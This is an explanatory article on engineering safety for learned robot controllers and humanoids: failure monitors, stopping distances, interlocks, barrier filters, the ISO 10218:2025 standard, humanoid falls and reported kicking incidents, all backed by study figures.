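Mahato and Ren trained a probe on OpenVLA's internal features in five simulated tasks, with 100 runs per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed runs, the probe ranked a step shortly before the failure above an earlier step 97% of the time. Ranking the steps by disagreement among actions was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When the image shifted around instead, the same probe was right 69% of the time. The 97% figure is inflated because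 the test runs began from the same starting positions as the training runs.

The alarms were much less impressive than the ranking. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of individual steps in runs with normal images exceeded it. A run has hundreds of steps, so the monitor still gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since the policy often fails with normal images too. In the runs with the black rectangle, the probes on the two best-performing layers gave warnings an average of 164 to 197 steps before the failure. But those probes had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps, and they warned six to ten times per run, so many of the early warnings may have been false alarms in runs that later happened to fail.

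VLA-Scope gives clearer figures. It uses OpenVLA's recent actions and internal features, along with the kind of alteration in the scene, to predict whether a run will fail. Zhu and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tasks, each time leaving the tested task out of the monitor's training data. The last column is calculated at 0.18 seconds per action, roughly how long OpenVLA took to compute one.

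| Actions so far | Failures detected | False alarms | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 36.1% | 2 s |
| 30 | 58.1% | 13.9% | 5 s |
| 60 | 70.7% | 12.5% | 11 s |

These figures count only whether the monitor's score was above the threshold at that moment. A cautious engineer would want the robot to stop the first time the score crossed the threshold. Under that rule, the monitor would have caught 83.5% of failures by the 60th action but also interrupted 50.7% of the successful runs. Each run could last 220 actions, so an alarm at the 60th left up to 29 seconds before the time limit, though the robot may have made the decisive mistake long before the limit.

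Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFECAST in simulation with π₀ and OpenVLA, and on a physical arm with π₀ and π₀-FAST. They mainly report combined scores, averaged over many thresholds, rather than separate detection rates, false-alarm rates or warning times. On the physical arm, SAFECAST scored 0.54 with π₀ and 0.81 with π₀-FAST, compared with 0.41 and 0.75 for the older SAFE probe, and 0.73 and 0.77 for the always-on dummy alarm. A constant alarm would be useless in a factory, but it does well on this measure when most runs fail.

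Podolinsky and colleagues also tested their probe on eight physical tasks. They measured the share of failures it caught before the robot made its mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. On tasks missing from its training data, the probe scored 25.8%, the best of the monitors tested. Flagging runs at random would score at most 20%. The evidence from physical robots is limited, but so far it gives little reason to trust a monitor on an unfamiliar task.

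### What can follow an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond by doing something better than carrying on. Slowing down is the mildest response. It reduces the energy of any blow and leaves more time for another reading. Stopping is usually safer, but an arm that stops against a person can pin them, and a humanoid that cuts its motors can fall over. An arm can also retreat along the path it has just taken, although somebody may have stepped into it since. One simple response that Mahato and Ren tried was to repeat the previous action, which could keep a moving arm heading towards whatever set off the alarm.

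Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how often a response could still save the task. They recorded the state of a simulated robot at regular intervals, returned to each recorded point and tried the possible responses many times. Of 66 failed OpenVLA runs, only 14 contained a point where carrying on would probably still have succeeded. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released anything it was holding and withdrew, the number rose to 34. In 87 other failures, by a deliberately weakened policy, the same script reduced the number of rescuable runs from 51 to 41, so a recovery motion needs as much testing as the policy it interrupts.

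Podolinsky and colleagues' probe also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, so that the response can match it. In one demonstration on a physical arm, the alarm paused the policy before the gripper could miss a toy mushroom. A correction moved the gripper towards the mushroom, and the policy then completed the task. They tested this in only a few demonstrations.

### Robots that ask for help

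A robot can also ask a person what to do. KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, introduced calibrated requests for help in language-guided robots. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model proposes up to four next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. Conformal calibration on earlier examples sets the minimum probability an option needs to stay on the list. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

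Calibration ensures that the list contains the right option in, say, 95% of cases. If the person always chooses correctly and the arm carries out the choice, the robot completes at least 95% of its tasks. In simulated and physical tests, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. The guarantee again requires new situations to resemble the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is less plausible over a sequence of steps. Ren and colleagues handle sequences by calibrating on whole tasks rather than single steps, but new tasks still have to come from the same range as the calibration tasks.

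KnowNo chooses between a few written options, whereas a vision-language-action model outputs a long stream of small motions, and its errors can build up gradually. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) therefore trained a small network to track how uncertain one such model, π₀-FAST, is about each part of its output. When trained with labels for every step, the network asked for help at 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones. A conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score asked at 12% and 3%. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses robots that ask too often because their calibrated lists of options are too long.

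Asking a person for help works best when the robot can wait safely and the person knows the answer. It doesn't help when the robot is confidently wrong, because the robot then has only one option left on its list, so it doesn't ask.

### Is there enough time to stop?

A warning helps only if it comes earlier than the time the robot needs to notice the problem and brake. Let v be the arm's speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. The arm travels:

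stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated benchmark, the policy takes a new image every 0.4 seconds, so the probe can't react to anything that happens in between. Suppose the palletising arm moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels up to 0.8 metres before the next image and 0.4 metres while braking, for a total of up to 1.2 metres. If the monitor requires two high scores in a row to avoid false alarms, as Mahato and Ren's does, the total rises to as much as 2 metres. At 0.25 metres per second, an arm that brakes after one high score would stop within about 11 centimetres.

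These studies measure the warning time before a dropped object or a missed deadline, not before the arm hits somebody. A monitor trained on task outcomes also does not learn to flag a dangerous motion in a run that succeeds. Protecting people requires separate sensors and stopping functions that engineers can verify.

### What false alarms do to people

The better a robot gets, the less an alarm means. Podolinsky and colleagues give the formula for the share of alarms that precede a real failure:

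share of true alarms = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. If half the runs fail, 94% of its alarms are true, but if only 1% fail, 14% are true. At that lower failure rate, the monitor on a palletising robot doing 60 tasks an hour would raise about three false alarms an hour and one true alarm every two hours.

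Because six out of seven alarms are false, somebody will probably soon press "resume" without looking, raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, especially when production is behind. The workers at the bottling plant had a similar experience with forklifts that kept stopping for strips of plastic.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms are worth tolerating if each one makes the robot stop and start the task again. Even if a detector recognised every failure immediately, the restarts would take more time than the early stops saved once false alarms occurred in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The simple monitor they examined most closely, which watched for an arm that had stopped making progress, had a false alarm rate of about 7%. They counted time and restarts but not injuries. A factory should accept far more false alarms to prevent a crushed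 chest than to save a minute of production, provided the alarm does prevent the injury.

False alarms can also add to the danger. If each of the three false alarms an hour brings a worker into the cell for a minute, somebody is inside 5% of the time, 50 times as much as in the earlier example of four hours a year. Many of the deaths described earlier happened on such visits. Cameras that let the worker check the scene from outside the fence would make most of these visits unnecessary.

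## How can engineers limit the harm whatever the controller does?

A gate switch that stops the palletising arm works equally well whether the program contains a mistake, the camera points at the ceiling or a neural network commands a senseless motion. Engineers therefore protect people with simple parts that can override the controller and work even when it is wrong. These parts can fail in only a few ways, so engineers can test them thoroughly and calculate how often they will break.

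Engineers apply protective measures in a set order. They first design out force and energy, for example by choosing a smaller arm, rounding the gripper's edges or moving a post that the arm could press someone against. They then add guards and safety functions for the hazards that remain. Instructions, training and warning signs come last, because they work only if everyone remembers and follows them. OSHA advises employers to rely on them only after exhausting the other options.

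The order matters most in situations nobody foresaw. If someone climbs the fence, a light arm will still hit them less hard than a heavy one moving at the same speed, but a warning sign on the gate doesn't protect a person who leans in over the conveyor.

### Fences, gates and locks

A fence keeps people away from the arm and stops some of what the arm might throw. Where people have to go in, opening an interlocked gate stops the robot. Closing the gate must not start the robot again, because the person who opened it may still be inside. Someone has to press a reset button outside the fence first, ideally where they can see the whole cell.

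In the December 2024 accident, a coworker pressed reset without knowing that someone was inside. Lockout prevents this, and so does a trapped-key system, in which the gate opens only with a key from the control panel. The worker takes the key inside, and the robot can't start until the key is back in the panel. A single key doesn't protect a second person who follows the first one in, so each person needs their own key or padlock.

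Some work on a robot requires the power to be on. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, quotes Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director of General Motors, who estimates that about 95% of repairs after a breakdown need power at some point. For such work, the programmer switches the robot to manual mode, which limits its speed, and holds a three-position enabling switch, usually on the teach pendant. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, since a frightened person may do either.

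People bypass safeguards that prevent them from doing their jobs. Taubitz investigated an accident at a car-parts supplier near Detroit, where an interlock cut all power to a robot cell when someone opened the gate, including power to a gauge that an operator had to calibrate from inside. A maintenance worker spent 40 minutes disabling the interlock. The robot then started while the operator was inside and injured her, though not seriously. The cell's design had made calibration impossible with the interlock working, yet the managers believed that nobody should ever disable one. A separate power supply for the gauge would have removed the reason for the bypass.

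### Three ways to stop

Electrical standards divide stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and the brakes stop the arm | The arm may leave its path, and hard braking wears the machine |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm along its path, then lose power | The arm needs working motors and motor control to slow down |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm and hold it still with the power on | The arm could still move |

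A category 2 stop suits a cell that people enter often, because the robot can resume quickly. A safety function has to check that the arm stays still and trigger an immediate stop if it moves. According to OSHA, the robot may restart without anyone pressing a button if sensors confirm that everyone has left. The driverless forklift at the bottling plant restarted in a similar way, so the safety of this arrangement depends on how well the sensors cover the cell.

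A stop can also create a hazard. If the gripper loses its suction along with the motor power, the box falls, and a robot that has to balance may fall over. The 2025 edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218, therefore requires a "normal stop" that brings the machine to rest without dropping the load, for uses such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* adds that this should discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

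In the new edition, the red emergency stop button has a default performance level of c, one grade below the level d for the protective stop that a gate or scanner triggers. The emergency stop has the lower level because it is a backup. It works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button, and a person pinned against a post usually can't reach it.

### Keeping a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors in place of some or all of the fence. A laser scanner or a safety-rated camera system detects people, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The distance at which it has to begin stopping is:

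protective distance = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's braking distance + margins

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.5 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.5 seconds.

- The person walks for the whole 0.6 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 metres.
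- The arm covers 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres before it starts to brake.
- While braking, its average speed is half of 1.5 metres per second, so it covers 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 metres.

The total is about 1.5 metres before adding margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a person can reach before the sensor detects them. A scanner near the floor detects legs, so an outstretched arm can add most of a metre to the distance.

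Nearly two-thirds of the 1.5 metres is the person's own movement, so stopping the robot quickly is as important as running it slowly. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 centimetres to the distance. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.73 metres. Many systems therefore slow the robot as someone approaches and stop it only if they come closer.

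The calculation is wrong if any of its inputs are wrong. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the same 0.6 seconds, more than the entire distance. If heavier boxes lengthen the braking time to 0.8 seconds, the cell needs 2.2 metres, and a scanner set for 1.5 will stop the arm too late. A scanner also can't detect someone behind a full pallet. If a worker steps behind one while the robot is stopped, the system may treat the area as empty and let the arm restart.

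### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people while it moves, but only gently. Some robots are too weak to do much harm. Stronger ones have safety functions that limit speed and force, often using torque sensors in the joints to stop the arm on contact. OSHA says that the robot must avoid contact with the face, temples and throat, and that testers should measure the force and pressure of each expected contact before the factory accepts the cell.

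This reduces productivity, because robots in such applications usually run at much lower speeds and payloads than they are capable of. Under the contact model described earlier, the light arm with a 5-kilogram load may press on a trapped chest only if it moves at 0.23 metres per second or less. At that speed, carrying an object two metres takes almost nine seconds, compared with one second at 2 metres per second.

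Engineers often combine this method with separation monitoring, so that the robot works at full speed when nobody is near and slows to a safe contact speed when someone approaches. This makes sense for a light arm, but a heavy arm's safe contact speed is so low that slowing down has little advantage over stopping.

Force limiting also depends on accurate load data, which many arms use to calculate how much torque to expect. If someone enters a load of 5 kilograms and the box weighs 15, gravity alone puts the calculation off by about 98 newtons, compared with a limit of 140 newtons for sustained pressure on a person's chest. The arm will keep stopping unnecessarily, or, if a technician widens the tolerance to prevent that, it may push much harder than intended before it stops.

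### A simple controller in reserve

Fences and scanners protect people but can't steer a robot around an obstacle. The Simplex architecture lets an unproven controller run the robot and switches to a simpler one when necessary. It dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), and it has become more important as controllers have begun to use machine learning.

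The Simplex architecture has three parts: a complex controller, a simple safety controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers verify the safety controller and the decision module in advance, so they don't have to verify the complex controller. Once the machine is safe and stable, the module can switch back to the complex controller, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

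The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. Suppose a learned policy moves an arm at up to 2 metres per second, and the safety controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. As in the earlier braking example, the arm needs 0.4 metres to stop. If the module checks every 0.05 seconds, the arm can travel another 0.1 metres between checks. The module therefore switches when the arm is 0.5 metres from the boundary it must not cross. Until then, the policy can command any motion within the speed limit.

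Engineers disagree on how to make sure the backup works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that thoroughly verifies the safety controller and the switching logic. Another makes no assumptions about the safety controller but has the computer keep calculating a safe trajectory during operation, so the robot can always fall back on the latest one. This is more flexible, but the calculation still needs an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings.

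A cautious decision module often takes over from the main controller, which slows the work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system for mobile robots that chooses between several safety controllers according to the situation, so the main controller can do more before it is overridden. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

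### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a program correct a dangerous command gradually, before a full stop becomes necessary. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality, h never becomes negative.

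For the arm in the last example, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v² / 2a

In this formula, d is the distance to the boundary, v the speed towards it and a the strongest braking, 5 metres per second squared. Working out the rate of change gives a limit on the acceleration u that the filter may pass on:

u ≤ a × (α × h / v − 1)

The table uses a speed of 2 metres per second and α = 2 per second.

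| Distance to the boundary | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.6 m | Accelerating at up to 3 m/s² |
| 1.4 m | 1.0 m | Holding the speed |
| 1.0 m | 0.6 m | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 0.4 m | 0 | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

If the policy's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest permitted command. For a real arm, a solver finds that command in several dimensions at once, so the arm can slide past an obstacle without stopping.

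The proof holds only if the numbers in the formula are correct. If an unusually heavy box reduces the real braking to 3 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 2 metres per second needs 0.67 metres to stop. A filter still set for 5 metres per second squared will leave it only 0.4 metres, so the arm will cross the boundary by 27 centimetres.

### Tests on vision-language-action models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *VLSA* that they were the first to put barrier functions on a vision-language-action model. In their system, a separate vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and a program encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that the gripper has to avoid. They tested the system with π₀.₅ in 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

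Later filters guard more of the robot. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) also protects the wrist and forearm, and tracks obstacles as they move. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding, and maps all occupied space instead of singling out one obstacle. All three filters left π₀.₅ unchanged.

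| Filter | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: gripper only | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal: gripper, wrist and forearm, moving obstacles | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: whole arm and held object | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the filters exactly. But Wilkinson and colleagues also reran the system from *VLSA* under their own conditions, where it avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs. A filter can also help a robot complete more tasks, partly because an arm that knocks things over often blocks its own way to the target.

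Physical tests are much smaller. Agarwal tested a small arm with a bottle or box in its way and counted contact in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. Wilkinson and colleagues had a person and a ball repeatedly enter the workspace of a Franka arm as it put a banana in a bowl. The arm completed the task twice, and its safety value stayed positive throughout. This demonstration is encouraging, but it doesn't give a collision rate.

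Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, ran a more systematic physical test. They placed an obstacle directly in the path of a Franka arm and ran each combination of task, model and training 20 times. Both models hit the obstacle every time without a filter, but had no collisions in 240 runs with the filter and familiar obstacles. By the rule for failure-free tests, this result rules out only collision rates above about 1 in 80.

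The filter also moved the arm into places where the policy had no training. With the filter, π₀.₅ succeeded in only 5% of runs on each of the two tasks. Without it, π₀.₅ had succeeded in 30% and 45%, but had been hitting the obstacle. The other model, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 40% with the filter. When Huang and colleagues added demonstrations that reached the goal by different routes, success rose to between 65% and 90%, still without collisions. These demonstrations couldn't replace the filter, because without it π₀.₅ avoided familiar obstacles in only 65% to 80% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 35% to 50%.

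### What the filters depend on

A barrier filter can protect only what it has correctly located. Agarwal deliberately shifted the estimated position of a stationary obstacle. The filter kept 92% of its benefit with an error of 25 millimetres and 73% with an error of 50 millimetres. When the obstacle moved 50 millimetres and the estimate did not change, the filter kept only 28%. In six of 624 other runs, the model that names the obstacle produced a plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded the wrong object.

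A different kind of filter needs even greater accuracy. The one in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) simulates several motions proposed by the policy and chooses the safest. With perfect information, it raised the share of π₀.₅'s runs that avoided violations such as pushing another object or pressing too hard from 70.5% to 94.0% on one group of tasks. On another group, a typical position error of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the gain. Choosing between very similar motions is probably more sensitive to small errors than keeping well away from an obstacle.

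A held object changes the robot's shape, and when Wilkinson and colleagues left it out of their model, the collision-free share fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. Even the full version failed when an object slipped a long way in the gripper or when the cameras never had a view of an obstacle. Speed is also a limit, because their map updates 40 times a second and a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 4 centimetres between updates. A fast enough obstacle will reach the arm however well the filter works.

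When no permitted command exists, Agarwal's program carries out the policy's original command, the opposite of what Simplex would do. Bolla found that in about 43% of cases where the policy's planned motion was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the same policy was safe either, so a backup is often necessary. Trying one of two prepared lifting motions whenever the planned one looked dangerous gave almost as much protection as the full system. That is good evidence for keeping a simple fallback, although lifting would be a poor choice if the person were above the arm.

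Barrier filters only partly follow the principle of protecting people with simple parts. The inequality is simple, and a computer can solve it in a few milliseconds or less. But its inputs often come from neural networks that identify and locate objects, and those networks can fail in the same unfamiliar lighting as the policy. A filter that uses measured distances to any solid surface is less vulnerable to this, because it can avoid a person without recognising one. Barrier filters help reduce collisions, but for now a powerful arm still needs an independent stop.

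### Hazards missing from the list

Engineers choose safeguards through a risk assessment. They list the tasks people will do, the hazards of each task and a measure against each hazard. A task that isn't on the list gets no safeguard. In the palletising cell, the assessment might cover programming the robot and changing pallets but not pulling a torn box out of the conveyor opening. A worker could then lean in under the arm even though the fence, the interlock and the reset button were working as designed.

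A copied assessment can also miss a hazard. OSHA wants a separate assessment for each cell, even if the equipment is identical, because one robot may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway. Taubitz recommends starting from the work, including breakdowns, and asking what power and access each job requires. He argues that what managers call a shortcut is often necessary to do the job. This approach would probably have caught the problem with the gauge near Detroit. It won't catch every hazard, which is another reason to reduce force and speed first.

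### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and the finished application and its cell in Part 2. Revising the 2011 edition took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The biggest change is that the new edition states requirements the old one only implied. Part 1 required just a few safety functions in 2011 and now requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

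For most safety functions, designers can now either use the default performance level in Part 2 or justify a different one with a more extensive risk assessment. The default is level d for the enabling switch and for the function that limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second in manual mode. Part 1 also introduces two classes of robot. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only level b. All others, including any palletising arm, belong to Class II. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that the standard specifies a maximum-force test for Class I.

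*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) highlights that manufacturers now have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Reaching through a conveyor opening to free a box seems to qualify. The new edition of the safety standard also adds cybersecurity requirements, since somebody who can change a robot's safety settings over a network can disable its protection. It doesn't cover household robots or service robots that interact with the public.

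### Machine learning inside a safety function

The main changes to the standard, as listed by ANSI, The Robot Report, and Hartmann and colleagues, include no rule specific to machine learning. A factory can use a learned controller for the robot's ordinary work if separate safety functions protect people whatever the controller does. Using a neural network inside one of those functions, for example to recognise people for separation monitoring, is much harder. The network would have to meet the same performance level as a scanner, and, as explained earlier, engineers can't calculate its failure rate from data on its parts.

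Testing and mathematical verification don't yet fill this gap. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as still out of reach and recommends Simplex as a practical complement. A 2024 ISO and IEC technical report, TR 5469, offers guidance on how AI might be used in safety functions but sets no requirements. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation doesn't ban AI from safety functions, but it requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

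A factory can use a learned person detector without relying on it for safety. The detector can slow the arm when someone is several metres away, while a conventional scanner stops the arm if they come closer. Engineers have to calculate the scanner's protective distance for the arm's full speed, because the detector may miss the person and fail to slow the arm.

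## What changes when powerful robots work among people without fences?

A palletising arm is bolted to the floor, so engineers know how far it can reach and where to put the fence. If its motors lose power, its brakes hold it still. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape and usually walks on two legs, so the area it can reach moves with it, and it falls over if its motors lose power in mid-step.

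People are also within the robot's reach much more often. In the earlier example, an arm made an unexpected motion once in 10,000 hours, and somebody was inside the fence 0.1% of the time. Suppose a humanoid fails just as rarely but shares an aisle with workers, and somebody is within its reach half the time. Dangerous encounters are then 500 times as frequent, even if the presence of people doesn't make failures more likely.

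The surroundings also vary more. An installer can test a palletising cell with the boxes, floor and lighting it will have in use. A robot that walks through a factory may meet a wet ramp, a trailing cable and a worker carrying a ladder in one morning, and no acceptance test can cover every combination. The robot's sensors can monitor its distance from people, but someone who steps out from behind a shelf may already be too close.

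### Why stopping may not be safe

Engineers say a machine is in a safe state when it no longer threatens anyone. For a fixed arm, this usually means standing still with the power off, which takes no energy or computation. A two-legged robot has to keep its motors and balance program running just to stand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "fail-passive gap". Cutting the power is a very dependable way to make most machines safe, but it makes a walking robot fall.

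Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell to find out where the established safety methods stop working. They put a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres partly enclosed by conveyors. A light curtain, a row of light beams, guards the open side. When someone interrupts the beams, a safety controller signals the robot by radio to halt, and the robot's own software brings it to a balanced stand.

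| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| The signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| The radio message travels to the robot | 30–39 ms |
| The robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

In the worst case, this adds up to about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. The robot may also be walking towards them. If the radio link fails, up to 192 milliseconds can pass before the robot begins to stop by itself. The total is then almost 1.3 seconds, in which the person walks 2 metres.

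Engineers can calculate failure rates for the light curtain and the safety controller in the usual way. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, two heavy-duty relays then cut the power, and together they fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. The humanoid uses its balance program instead of those relays. The program depends on an ordinary computer, and nobody has established how often the program fails, so the safety function as a whole has no performance level.

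Ding and colleagues cut the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds all 12 times. This is promising, but 12 trials without a fall can't rule out a fall rate of one in five.

How long a walking robot takes to stop also depends on where it is in its stride when the signal arrives. It can slow down quickly if both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can knock it off balance. Engineers therefore have to calculate the protective distance from the slowest stop rather than the average one.

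Sometimes a robot can't stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to recognise these moments. They recorded the positions and speeds of a G1's joints during a task, recreated those moments in simulation and triggered the stopping program from each one. If the simulated robot reached a stable stand without a fall or collision, they labelled the moment as stoppable. Most moments were stoppable, so they concentrated further simulations on the cases that were hardest for the network to classify. The trained network can trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which it would fall.

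*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, a paper from September 2026, uses two learned estimates of whether a stop is feasible to decide how a humanoid robot should respond. If both are favourable, the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise its joints resist motion as though moving through thick oil, so it falls more slowly than it would with limp joints.

Like other runtime monitors, these methods work less well in unfamiliar situations. Sun and colleagues limited their method to a known task in a known environment, so its predictions are least dependable when a stranger bumps into the robot or the floor is unexpectedly slippery. The method may well prevent many falls, but Ding and colleagues point out that a network trained on data doesn't supply the failure rate that a safety certificate requires.

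Manufacturers already use similar responses. When someone presses the emergency stop on Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. According to a Rainbow Robotics manual, the emergency stop on one of the company's legged robots makes all the joints resist movement but switches off control, so the robot may sink to the floor. The company warns against using the button for everyday stops.

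### How hard does a humanoid fall?

A standing robot stores energy because gravity can pull it down. If its mass is 70 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases:

energy = mass × g × drop = 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 J

That is more than half of what the heavy palletising arm carries at 2 metres per second, and 18 times what the light arm carries. The robot can do this without powerful motors or a program that commands a dangerous motion.

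We can estimate the speed of the fall by treating the robot as a uniform rod 1.6 metres tall that pivots at its feet. The top of the rod hits the floor at almost 7 metres per second, with an effective mass of about 23 kilograms. From a lean of ten degrees, the fall takes about a second, so an alert adult might step clear, but a person kneeling to tie a shoelace probably wouldn't. A standing person would absorb less energy because the robot would hit them partway down. After toppling 45 degrees, it has released only about 160 joules. A person on the floor is in the most danger, because the robot can pin their head or chest against it.

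Crouching before a fall reduces the energy of the impact. If the 70-kilogram robot first lowers its centre of mass by 0.4 metres, its leg motors absorb half of the 550 joules, leaving about 275. But crouching requires power, a working controller and time. Even a free fall of 0.4 metres takes 0.29 seconds, and a controlled crouch takes longer.

Engineers have also trained robots to fall more gently. In simulation, the controller in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the robot's peak force against the ground by 68.3%, compared with letting the walking program run until impact. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found that, of several ways of falling, going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. Cutting the power makes a robot go limp, so it is a poor choice for the robot as well as for anyone under it.

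However, both studies measured forces on the robot, and a motion that protects a robot could hurt a bystander. The *SafeFall* robot sometimes stretched out an arm to absorb the impact or turned its waist 180 degrees. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that people protect their heads first and may sacrifice an arm, while the owner of a commercial robot wants no part of it to break. A controller for shared spaces would need to put the safety of people nearby ahead of protecting any part of the robot.

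Padding is simpler and works without power. An unprotected humanoid in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) broke down after one or two hard falls, while the same model with protectors survived more than 30. The padding would probably soften a blow to a person too, but these tests measured damage to the robot. To find out, an engineer would have to repeat them with a crash-test dummy under the falling robot.

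### Kicks, falls and failed stops

Most reported injuries caused by humanoid robots have happened at public shows. On 1 June 2026, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, hit a boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and the area had no clear barriers. The boy's mother said he wasn't seriously hurt.

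The robot was apparently performing a set routine. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that such shows use programmed moves and that the boy leaned in close during the kick. If so, the accident resembles those with conventional robots, because the machine carried out a planned motion and nothing stopped it when a person came too near. The exact cause is not established, according to the AI Incident Database, and an operator may have been steering the robot at the time.

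Lim compares the force of the G1's kick, about 100 newtons, to an impact from a 10-kilogram object, but 100 newtons is just the weight of that object at rest. The contact model described earlier gives over 500 newtons for a foot with an effective mass of 2 kilograms that hits a small child's abdomen at 4 metres per second. Those inputs are guesses, but the result shows why a static force is a bad guide to a kick. According to Futurism figures quoted in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), the G1 weighs only about 32 kilograms, but its joints can produce over 100 newton metres of torque.

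A more serious injury happened in November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, where a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. The operator was still in training, and there was no barrier or dedicated attendant. The family later settled with the company that operates the museum.

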